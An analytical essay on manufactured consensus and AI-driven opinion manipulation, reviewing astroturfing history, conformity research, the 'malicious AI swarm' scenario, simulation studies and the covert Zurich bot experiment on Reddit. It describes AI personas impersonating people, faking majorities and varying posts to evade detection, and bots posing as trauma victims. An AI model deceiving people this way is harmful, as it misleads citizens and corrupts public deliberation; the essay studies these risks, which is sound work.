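# Manufactured Consensus and Opinion Manipulation by AI as a Threat to Self-Government

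## What self-government needs from public opinion

Manufactured consensus is a false appearance, produced by a few actors, that many independent people agree. Campaigns, companies and governments were paying for crowds and planting letters long before computers. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made the practice cheaper by letting one operator write as thousands of different people, answer opinion surveys, send comments to regulators and argue with voters one at a time. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) call the result synthetic consensus when AI produces the voices. They expect it to come from AI swarms, which are sets of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities, coordinate towards a goal and adapt to responses with little human oversight. How bad this could get is an open question, with views ranging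 from a nuisance that voters learn to ignore to an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

Under self-government, public decisions reflect the considered views of citizens, who can also reverse those decisions. This requires officials to find out what citizens think, and citizens to find out what other citizens think. Neither group can observe opinions directly, so both rely on signals.

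Elections are the most formal channel for public opinion and the hardest to forge, because officials check who is voting and count each person once. But they are infrequent, and a vote for a senator reveals little about what the voter wants done about rents or refineries. Between elections, legislators and agencies rely on polls, letters, the written comments that many agencies invite before adopting a rule, and the conversations they come across in public and online. Citizens use much the same sources to judge whether their view is common and whether it is worth speaking up.

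People can fake all of this evidence of public opinion. A pollster can invent numbers, a paid respondent can let software fill in the answers, and anyone with a list of names can file comments under them. President Nixon had campaign staff send him falsified telegrams of support, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying*. Even an honestly counted election can be distorted if voters chose based on a false idea of what their neighbours wanted. Outside the polling station, there is seldom any check that one person gets only one voice. The effort of writing used to provide some of that check. A personal letter took an evening to write, and a member of Congress could treat that time as a sign that the writer cared. A language model can now produce the letter without that effort.

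### What counts as manufactured consensus

Manufactured consensus misleads people about how many speakers there are and whether they are independent, even if what they say is true. This differs from lying about facts, and the same distinction appears in research on astroturfing, the practice of presenting an organised or paid campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026), a review of that research, objects to treating astroturfing as a synonym for disinformation. On its account, a group that poses as a private individual to post a sincere message is astroturfing, but a politician who publishes a lie under her own name is not.

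The word "astroturfing" goes back to August 1985, when Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas said of a large volume of mail about insurance provisions that a Texan "can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf", a brand of artificial grass. Barry Popik's *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* traces the remark to the Washington Post and shows that the liquor-tax campaign often linked to it was connected to a separate comment from April 1986.

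Open advocacy differs from manufactured consensus. A trade association that signs its advertisement may be loud and one-sided, but readers know to count it as one voice. Organised campaigns by real people are harder to classify. In 1985 insurers fighting a tax on employee benefits flooded Congress with 7 million preprinted, postage-paid cards, according to Time's *Peddling Influence*. If the people who signed such cards exist and meant what they signed, Congress learned something true, though much less than it would have from 7 million separately written letters. The 1986 liquor campaign used clip-out newspaper coupons, and Bentsen reported that a third of the 190 that reached his office had been altered to support the tax increase, so the sponsor plainly didn't invent those senders. A campaign becomes manufactured consensus when its organiser signs for people who never agreed, or hides that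 the campaign has an organiser. This boundary is not settled. Alloing and colleagues note that some scholars also count secret funding of a genuine citizens' movement as astroturfing.

Persuasion means changing someone's view by any communication, honest or not. Manipulation is narrower. It means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, for instance by hiding who is speaking. A chatbot that poses as a worried neighbour and changes one voter's mind has manipulated that voter without faking widespread agreement. An influence operation, which is an organised and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does, may manipulate individuals, fake widespread agreement and tell plain lies.

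### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

A false crowd can influence policy without changing anyone's mind on the issue. Suppose a legislator privately favours a clean-air rule but drops it because faked emails lead her to think her district hates it. Her view of the rule hasn't changed, but her second-order belief, her belief about what other people believe, has. The two kinds of belief are connected, because people treat the agreement of others as evidence of what is true or acceptable (psychologists call this social proof). But an experiment that measures only opinions on the issue can miss the effect on second-order beliefs.

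The best-known evidence on false majorities comes from Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch seated one real subject among students he had coached, and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the coached students all gave the same wrong answer. People who match such lines without pressure err less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the false majority in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never yielded.

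When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, some said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Others had suspected that the majority were following the first speaker or had been fooled by an optical illusion, but gave in anyway. Psychologists now distinguish informational conformity, in which people change their minds about the lines because they assume others are more likely to be correct, from normative conformity, in which they keep their own view but go along to avoid the social consequences of standing apart.

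Adding opponents increased subjects' errors only up to a point. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a large effect. One truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of the rate under a unanimous majority, and even a dissenter whose answers were further off than the majority's reduced them to 9%. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 348 people who made predictions with advice from panels of one, three or five AI systems. High consensus on the panel led people to rely on it too much, and a single dissenting system eased the pressure. Participants knew that the advisers were machines, so the study provides little evidence about the influence of hidden ones.

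If Asch's curve holds for politics, most of ten thousand fake accounts would add little to the pressure on any one reader. They would be more useful for surrounding very many readers with three or four voices each, and for drowning out or driving off the occasional real dissenter. It is far from certain that the curve does hold for politics. Asch studied male college students, face to face, judging something they could see, and he doubted that propagandists can sell any opinion regardless of its merits.

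Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who ran a German polling institute, proposed in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that people keep track of which opinions are gaining ground, and that those who feel their side is losing go quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their side look smaller than it is, which silences more of them. To test this, she had interviewers ask people separately what they thought and what they believed most people thought. In a 1971 survey on whether West Germany should recognise East Germany, the two camps were almost equal in size, yet 49% of supporters and 57% of opponents thought most people agreed with them.

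She also asked respondents to imagine a long train journey on which the talk turned to a controversial subject. Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany, 53% of those who welcomed this said they would join in, against 28% of those who feared it, although the fearful were the larger group. The gap held both among people interested in politics and among those who were not. The result is still only a correlation, and it rests on what people said they would do in an imagined situation. Supporters of socialism may have been more talkative for reasons unrelated to expecting to win. On two of her topics, minorities of 17 to 25% were at least as willing to speak as the majority, which she attributed to a "hard core" that no longer minded isolation.

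The economist Timur Kuran supplied the mathematics of the silent crowd. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to know why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions took almost everyone by surprise, their leaders included. Sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Kuran's explanation is preference falsification: people convey in public a preference that differs from the one they hold in private. Let x stand for someone's private preference, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let S be the share of the public, weighted by influence, that this person expects to side openly with the opposition. The person declares for the opposition when

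F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here F and f are the social rewards of belonging to the opposition's camp and the government's, each of which grows with the size of the camp, and N is the satisfaction of being true to oneself. A small rise in S makes the people closest to switching change sides, which raises S for everyone else. A government that looked unshakeable can therefore lose its support very fast, even if x doesn't change.

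S is a second-order belief about the size of the opposition, and the inequality works the same way whether or not that belief is accurate. Kuran wrote about real crowds, but his reasoning extends easily to fake ones. A regime that fakes supporters lowers S, and a foreign operator who fakes protesters raises it. The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe private preferences under a repressive government at the time. It also suggests a limit on the danger in democracies. Kuran defines x, the private preference, as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, so regular secret ballots reveal it every few years.

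### Why a crowd is only worth its independence

Asch ended his article by remarking that consensus, to be productive, "requires that each individual contribute independently". The Marquis de Condorcet had found a mathematical reason for this in 1785. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If the voters are competent (each is right more often than not) and independent, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and huge groups are almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

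Suppose each voter copies one prominent voice with probability r and otherwise judges alone, with a 0.6 chance of being right. When that voice is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.6 × (1 − r). The majority of a large crowd still reaches the right answer only if this stays above one half, which requires r to be below one sixth. Copying isn't always harmful, since someone who follows a well-informed adviser may do better than she would alone. But a manipulator who controls the voice people copy can produce a wrong majority without convincing most voters.

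The same point applies to a single reader. Suppose she thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, then reads endorsements of it from what appear to be ten different people. Suppose also that she would be 1.5 times as likely to see each endorsement if the claim were true as if it were false. If the endorsements are independent, the odds multiply to about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power), and she should be about 98% confident. If one source wrote all ten, they count as one endorsement, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and she should be 60% confident. If she mistakes them for independent endorsements, she will be overconfident by 38 percentage points, even if every message is sincere and well argued.

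The problem gets worse once she knows that such fakery happens. Suppose a single voice endorses the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 40% if it is false, which gives the same 1.5 to 1 ratio, and she allows a 1% chance that one such voice wrote all ten messages. The unanimity is itself suspicious, because ten independent people rarely all agree, while ten accounts run by one author always do. Her confidence should fall from 98% to about 75%. The possibility of fakery therefore makes real crowds much less informative to her, even when nobody has faked anything.

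Most dependence is partial. For n voices with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the number of independent voices that would carry as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula compares the variance of the average of n correlated answers with that of an average of independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, a correlation few people would notice, 1,000 answers are as informative as about 20 independent ones. A hundred answers are already equivalent to about 17, and adding more can't raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 20.

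Real people's opinions are correlated too. People who live beside the same refinery agree about its smoke because they all breathe it, and their agreement should count. Correlation becomes a problem when the audience cannot see it and so cannot discount it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that citizens may overestimate the informational value of artificial consensus. Condorcet's reasoning also applies only to questions with a right answer. Much of politics concerns what people want, and there the harm of a false crowd is simpler, because it gives one person's wishes the weight of many people's.

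### Questions to ask of every case

Manufactured consensus can mislead citizens about what other citizens think, or it can mislead officials about what citizens think. The remedies differ because an agency can telephone a sample of the people who wrote to it to check what they think, which a reader scrolling through replies cannot do.

Manufactured consensus may involve faking the speakers' identity, their number, their independence, the content of what they said, or several of these together. A form letter with a real signature does not involve faking any of them.

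Counts of accounts and posts measure the operator's effort, and counts of views measure reach, but neither shows that anyone changed their beliefs, let alone their decisions. Researchers who run experiments usually report an effect in percentage points, which is the difference between the treated and control groups on a 0–100 scale or in the share of people holding a view. Some instead report the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread, which lets readers compare studies that used different scales.

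The harm from manipulating public opinion depends partly on whether citizens can still correct the result. Deception does less damage when it is exposed before a vote than after, and when it leads to a rule an agency can reopen rather than a decision nobody can reverse. Self-government includes citizens' power to reverse what was done in their name, so manipulation that takes away that power differs in kind from manipulation that leaves it intact.

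## The AI swarm scenario

In a four-page paper published in Science on 22 January 2026, Schroeder and 21 co-authors argue that AI could weaken citizens' control over public decisions. The co-authors include the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They define a new kind of influence operation, list the technical advances behind it, and reason about how it would affect a democracy. They report no experiment of their own.

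### What makes a swarm

They define a malicious AI swarm as a system that (1) maintains lasting identities and memory, (2) coordinates towards shared goals while varying its tone and content, (3) adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses, (4) operates with minimal human oversight and (5) can work across platforms.

Older botnets do little of this. Many accounts post, share or like the same thing on a manually set schedule until the platform's ranking algorithm treats the message as popular. The repetition also exposes them, because detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Operations with human writers can avoid the copied script, but they pay for every hour of writing, and Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian campaign of 2016 as a case where cost and pace limited the work. A swarm would vary its posts as human writers do, at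 a cost closer to that of scripted bots.

They name five advances that make this possible. Agents no longer need central command for every move, so one adversary could run thousands of personas that adapt locally and synchronise occasionally. Software can map social networks, which lets an operator find communities and tailor appeals to them. Realistic profile pictures, fitting slang and irregular posting times defeat detectors that look for synchrony. Swarms may also learn to improve themselves by testing many versions of a message and spreading the ones that work. Finally, agents don't tire, so they can stay in a community for long periods and gradually shift its conversation. Self-improvement is the most speculative of these advances, and they say it depends on the swarm getting enough feedback.

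Parts of this scenario already exist. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues published a follow-up, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which sorts AI-enabled operations into four levels. At the lowest level, people use a model to write, translate or vary posts. At the second, people still largely direct sets of fake personas. At the third, groups of agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the highest, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. The researchers found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect hybrid operations first, in which people supply local knowledge, accounts and credibility while models supply volume.

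Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) similarly states that, as of August, the company had not seen hostile actors use AI agents extensively at scale. The closest real match to the swarm scenario came to light a month later, when US officials told The New York Times that AI agents had handled every stage of campaigns by Iranian, Chinese and Israeli groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). One Israeli firm says its work was defensive research.

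### From scattered posts to pressure on institutions

Suppose an operator wants people to believe that hardly anyone trusts the electoral commission. Fake members of a farmers' group, a student forum and a church page each say they distrust it, writing the way that community writes. Other fake accounts like the posts. Someone who comes across these posts together in a feed sees people who rarely agree sharing the same distrust. Schroeder and colleagues call the result an "illusion of majority agreement", and they think it persuades partly because it seems to bridge political divides.

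The reader's second-order belief changes next. She has learned nothing new about the commission, but she now thinks that many people distrust it. Citizens then update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence", the authors write. They cite no source for this claim, although much of their argument depends on it. Asch's experiments lend it some support, although judging lines in a room differs from forming political opinions. Experiments that put people among AI majorities test it more directly.

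Her speech may change too. If she comes to agree with the complaint and repeats it, deleting the fake accounts won't remove it, because a real citizen is now spreading it. If she still trusts the commission, she may keep quiet, as Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts.

Institutions come under pressure when someone with authority treats online conversation as public opinion. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, who apply the scenario to Mali and Ethiopia, warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers could mistake synthetic agreement online for the national mood. In the Africa region defined by the UN's International Telecommunication Union, only 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, which limits how many people a swarm can reach directly. But that minority includes many of the journalists, civil servants and politicians who set the agenda. When a radio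 host repeats a claim from a post, listeners also lose any clues the post contained about where the claim came from.

The Science article gives much stronger evidence for the elements of this chain than for the chain as a whole. It cites studies in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones, and in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs in the laboratory. It also cites deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The rest is projection, and the article calls the pathways "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward coordinated messaging and value engagement over authenticity. It also describes that business model as the dominant one today, so by its own account the condition is at least partly met. The larger uncertainty is whether people would respond as the chain requires.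 *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats this as an open question, noting that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but that it remains unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

### Harassment, withdrawal and emergency rule

Other pathways in the article depend less on persuasion. Thousands of personas could direct abuse at a politician, journalist or whistleblower, adjusting to the target's replies while looking like a spontaneous public reaction. The target might leave public life before monitoring teams could distinguish the campaign from real criticism. Schroeder and colleagues cite no case of a swarm doing this. But the harm doesn't require anyone to believe the abuse, so doubts about whether AI can change opinions barely weaken the argument.

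A second group of harms arises when citizens realise that much of what they read online may be machine-made. They may trust it less and retreat into private groups or silence. The authors say this shift has already begun, and they don't treat it as purely bad. Private groups can offer better context and more safety, though their members meet fewer opposing views. Some operators may welcome exposure, since news of a fake campaign can spread as much confusion as the campaign would have. Real people may also be accused of being bots.

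This distrust partly works against the first chain. A reader who assumes every thread is fake is hard to fool with a false majority, so the same operation is unlikely to do both kinds of damage to the same person at full strength. The article's predictions about social divisions are in similar tension. Swarms would fake agreement across groups, but would also feed each group a separate version of reality that keeps groups apart. An operator could choose either, and the article gives no way of predicting which would be more common or more effective.

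When AI-written posts fill feeds, users and ranking algorithms may rely on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Attention would then concentrate on celebrities, political elites and big brands, and a few voices would again dominate public conversation. According to the paper, this could also make the public sphere more resilient if people turn to professional journalism and those outlets remain open and diverse. The paper also mentions the seeding of AI training data and cites an operation that already seems to be doing it.

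The most serious pathway ends in what the paper calls "emergency" rule. A swarm spreads small but growing doubts about electoral commissions, courts or statistics offices. As confidence in these bodies falls, the public may tolerate a postponed election or the rejection of a certified result, particularly if deepfakes of invented civic leaders endorse the move. The paper introduces this step with the words "taken to extremes" and gives no example.

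The postponement would also take away citizens' power to reverse decisions. A swarm can't bring it about alone, because a government has to announce it and courts, officials and security forces have to go along. The scenario therefore needs a faction already willing to break the rules. *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), a press release from BI Norwegian Business School, one lead author's university, uses the phrase "new existential threat", but the article itself does not.

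### What could hold swarms back

Schroeder and colleagues write that growing public scepticism towards unverified content, renewed demand for accountable journalism, and migration to smaller communities could weaken these effects. They also expect platforms to step in, because they lose income when users leave.

That last force is weaker than it first appears. The authors expect platforms to aim for a level of fakery that keeps engagement high and users in place, rather than to remove it all. They also note that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users often can't tell a sophisticated bot from a person. Users who don't notice the fakes have no reason to leave, so this commercial pressure would be weakest against the swarms that hide best.

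Models also perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes fully automated campaigns in those languages less convincing. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that the lack of data that limits the models also weakens automated moderation and fact-checking, and that attackers can hire local speakers.

### Simulated crowds

Researchers cannot ethically release a swarm into a real election, so several groups have simulated publics with language models. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, gave 200 agents the stance histories of real Reddit users and let them discuss a topic for 50 rounds. They then repeated the discussion with 80 more agents, all arguing against the initial majority. A language model labelled the stance of each post as for, against or impossible to infer.

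| Topic and side the AI agents took | Share of simulated people on that side, without AI agents | With 80 AI agents | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Capitalism, against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Feminism, against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |
| Brexit, in favour | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |

The effect varied greatly between topics. He and colleagues suggest that a weak consensus is easier to overturn than a strong one, but their figures fit this poorly. Without AI agents, 89.4% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and 79.5% in favour of feminism, yet capitalism lost the most support.

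Further runs on abortion varied the number of AI agents and how long they stayed. Among the 200 simulated people, five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. When 80 agents left after round 10, the share against abortion ended 1 point higher than it did without them. When they stayed until round 30, it ended 5.5 points higher. In a separate set-up, a single AI agent among 50 simulated people raised the opposing share from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone could see its posts. Since 20 less visible agents had no detectable effect, this suggests that exposure matters more in this model than the number of accounts.

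Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, tested that distinction in a preregistered study of 448 trials. Twelve simulated people discussed a platform policy question for six rounds. Either one hostile account posted to all of them or four hostile accounts took turns, and in both conditions each simulated person saw exactly one hostile post per round. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts shifted opinion 0.057 points more than one account did among the smaller models and 0.040 points less among the larger ones. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

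This counts against the idea that many accounts persuade better than one simply because there are more of them. But it doesn't test Asch's situation, because nobody in the simulation faced several opponents at once. Real campaigns also use extra accounts to reach more people.

The largest of these simulations comes partly from authors of the Science article. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, compared 13 pairs of runs with 10,000 simulated civilians each, adding 1,000 AI operators to one run in every pair. On a scale from 0 to 10, the operators raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. Each time a civilian saw a relevant post, the program changed that civilian's view by

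Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive another language model judged the post to be, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is how readily that civilian's views change, r is a discount for repetition, λ is a rate set for the topic, d is the direction of the post and γ is the judging model's confidence. The researchers chose this rule, and it makes simulated people shift their views when they see a relevant post from a trusted source. The simulation can show how a campaign's posts travel and add up under that rule, but not whether the rule describes real people. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

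### How well models imitate people changing their minds

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested the belief update that such simulations repeat in every round. The researchers asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including a universal basic income, then showed them three Reddit comments on each topic and asked again. Each of six language models then played every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting view, and read the same comments.

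Given the real starting views, five of the six models showed no systematic lean. All six were still inaccurate about individuals, with average errors from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models chose neutral answers too often. They also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and their rankings of which comments were convincing were almost unrelated to the participants' own. When the models had to guess the starting views from the personal details, all six failed to reproduce the final views as well.

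Pohl and colleagues conclude that a long simulation is likely to become inaccurate even if it begins with real opinions, because each round builds on the previous round's small errors. They call this simulation drift. A simulation by He and colleagues began with real users' stance histories but ran for 50 rounds. By the end of the runs without AI agents, none of the 200 simulated people opposed feminism, and 81% expressed no identifiable view on Brexit. A real forum would be unlikely to end up like that, so the baseline against which they measured the AI agents' influence is doubtful.

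The direction of the error is hard to guess. Models that change their views too readily would exaggerate a swarm's influence, while models that move only in small steps would miss the occasional person who changes sides completely. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), another study of interacting models, cautions against using such models in place of human populations without independent validation.

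Simulations are more reliable for studying the swarm than for studying the voters it targets. Schroeder and colleagues recommend using them to test detectors, because defenders cannot see how a hostile swarm makes decisions. A simulated swarm account is much the same as a real one, since a language model runs both, but a language model can only imitate a voter, and so far the imitation is rough. Artificial publics can therefore show how agents might coordinate, whether a detector would catch them, and which assumptions a predicted effect depends on. The percentages in the table above are not forecasts of how many real people would change sides.

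## Experiments with AI majorities and hidden bots

Simulations of voters cannot show whether real people yield to a majority of AI agents. Several researchers have therefore put people in roughly the position of Asch's subjects, with AI agents in place of his coached students.

### Small groups with AI agents

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a group-chat experiment with 127 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant discussed a factual claim and a value question, such as a policy preference, with three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over four rounds of chat, participants repeatedly rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100. Lee and Lee randomly assigned them to one of three versions. In the majority version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority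 version, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. The diffusion version began like the minority version, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and most when they faced a united majority. The changes were 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than in the diffusion version, depending on the round. People who faced a lone opponent changed their opinions least. On value questions, the changes were smaller and less consistent. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, a fake crowd could spread a false claim about vote counting more easily than it could change what people want from a government.

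However, the measure of opinion change counts movement in either direction, and some participants moved away from the agents' position. Those who found the agents repetitive or scripted often suspected coordinated pressure and became more committed to their original view. The majority's effect on the direction of change fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Lee and Lee attribute the results to agreement among the agents, independent of content, but people who faced three opponents also read more counter-arguments than people who faced one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of facing more opponents from the effect of reading more arguments.

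An AI agent can also influence people by appearing to be persuaded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site talk about healthy eating with an agent that tried to improve their habits. Some participants were joined by a second agent, introduced as "Dialogue Agent 'Yuu'", which was sceptical at first. When Yuu said it was convinced in the third of five turns, participants' attitudes changed more than when the persuader worked alone. They changed most if Yuu and the participant had chatted beforehand. When Yuu remained unconvinced, attitudes changed less. This suggests that someone running fake accounts could gain more from adding one apparent convert than from adding another advocate.

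In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), participants chose how much of their $5 payment to give to Save the Children, discussed giving with five AI agents, and then chose again. The average gift rose from $0.23 to $1.04 among participants whose agents matched their ethnicity, gender, age and occupation. Among those whose agents had different identities, it rose from $0.16 to $0.38, which was not quite statistically significant. Participants knew that the group wasn't real, yet one explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

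Only 29 people completed this study. Eight of the 13 with similar agents raised their gift, compared with four of the 16 with dissimilar ones. If one of those eight had kept the amount the same, the difference would no longer have been significant by the test Feng and colleagues used. The study also had no group that chose twice without a discussion.

Lee and Lee treat their participants as users of an AI system but don't explicitly state what they told them. Sasaki and Inaba's participants, like Feng's, knew they were talking to machines. None of the three experiments included a version that passed the same agents off as people, so none shows how disguising the agents would have changed the pressure on participants. In a related test, Tsuchiya and Baba gave their AI advisers a more human-like manner. Participants found these advisers more useful on some tasks but did not conform to them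 more on average. Because the advisers were openly artificial, this result may not apply to machines that people believe are human.

### Groups that mix people and machines

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs, if any, were in their session. Groups of 24 players spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape, each time with a new random partner. Both players earned more when their descriptions matched more closely, so groups had good reason to settle on common wording. Chen and colleagues varied the share of AI players.

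| AI players in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

A few AI agents helped people agree, but a larger number hindered agreement. When agents made up three quarters of the group, the group reached agreement again, but on the agents' wording. The group with 12.5% AI players shared words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 75% mostly shared words like "triangle" and "square". People in the mostly AI group also reported agreeing less with the final description than people in the mostly human group did. They had publicly adopted wording they did not much like, which resembles Kuran's preference falsification.

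Afterwards, participants reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was human, and rated how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. After controlling for the description's length and its similarity to other descriptions, Chen and colleagues found that participants were 0.46 points less willing on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI. This effect reversed in the group with 75% AI players, but that group contained only six people.

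Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding an agent's identity removes a protective human tendency, but their evidence is suggestive at best. Players guessed who was a machine partly from the writing, so they may have disliked dull geometric descriptions rather than machines. The experiment also tested each proportion of AI players in only one group, where a single influential player could have swayed the result. Finally, the game paid people to match each other and did not involve political views.

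In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) concealed which statements came from machines. They arranged 25 positions in a grid and seeded them with statements for and against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new person or AI at each position read the neighbouring statements, picked the one that "this group would most likely agree with", and rewrote it. The task therefore measured what participants thought others would agree with rather than their own views.

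In the grid that was half AI, statements against the claim disappeared. The final variance in opinion was 0.20, compared with 0.45 in the all-human grid (each statement was scored −1, 0 or +1). But Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these grids only once and call the results preliminary. The AI participants produced half the statements in the mixed grid, which could account for much of the difference. They also had no side to promote, so the experiment tested the effect of hidden machines in a group, not of a hidden campaign.

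### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested hidden bots on r/ChangeMyView, a public Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that convince them to reconsider. The researchers' accounts posted AI-written replies without saying so. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous extended abstract, describes their method and results.

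The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The community version used a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 replies to each post, and a model picked the winner through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the text for harmful content, and the reply usually appeared about 15 minutes after the post.

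Some accounts invented identities to go with their arguments, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released, and found that 43% included a claim to a personal, professional or experiential identity. The profiling model's instructions also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

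The abstract covers replies to 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, which left 478. The last column below shows a stricter calculation, which counts every deleted post as a failure and assumes deletions were spread evenly across the three versions.

| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | If deleted posts count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
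| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 8.1% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 7.6% |
| AI, community style | 9.0% | 5–14% | 4.1% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% | – |

All three versions beat the human rate even on the harsher calculation. The personalised replies would have ranked in the 99th percentile of the forum's regular commenters. Personal data added little, since the rates in the first two rows are well within each other's margin of error.

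The comparison between AI and people is less sound than the comparison between AI versions. The researchers randomised which AI version answered a post, but not whether an AI or a person did. The human rate also covers every direct reply to a poster, including hasty ones, while the system posted only the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also ranked the AI against individual users, which partly addresses this problem. The selected AI replies seem to have done far better than the average comment, but we don't know how they would compare with replies from a person who wrote several drafts and chose the best.

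According to the abstract, users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments, but nobody had asked them, and suspicious readers may have moved on without saying anything. Reddit's systems may have been better at spotting the bots than its users were. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed, though it notes some confusion over the order of events. The comments also had a recognisable style. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% cited outside sources and 93% contained explicit disagreement or correction, both well above the rates earlier research found in human comments on the forum.

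### The outcry

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the trial on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that their question was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't debating bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Such a loss of trust would be a harm even if the bots had changed no one's mind.

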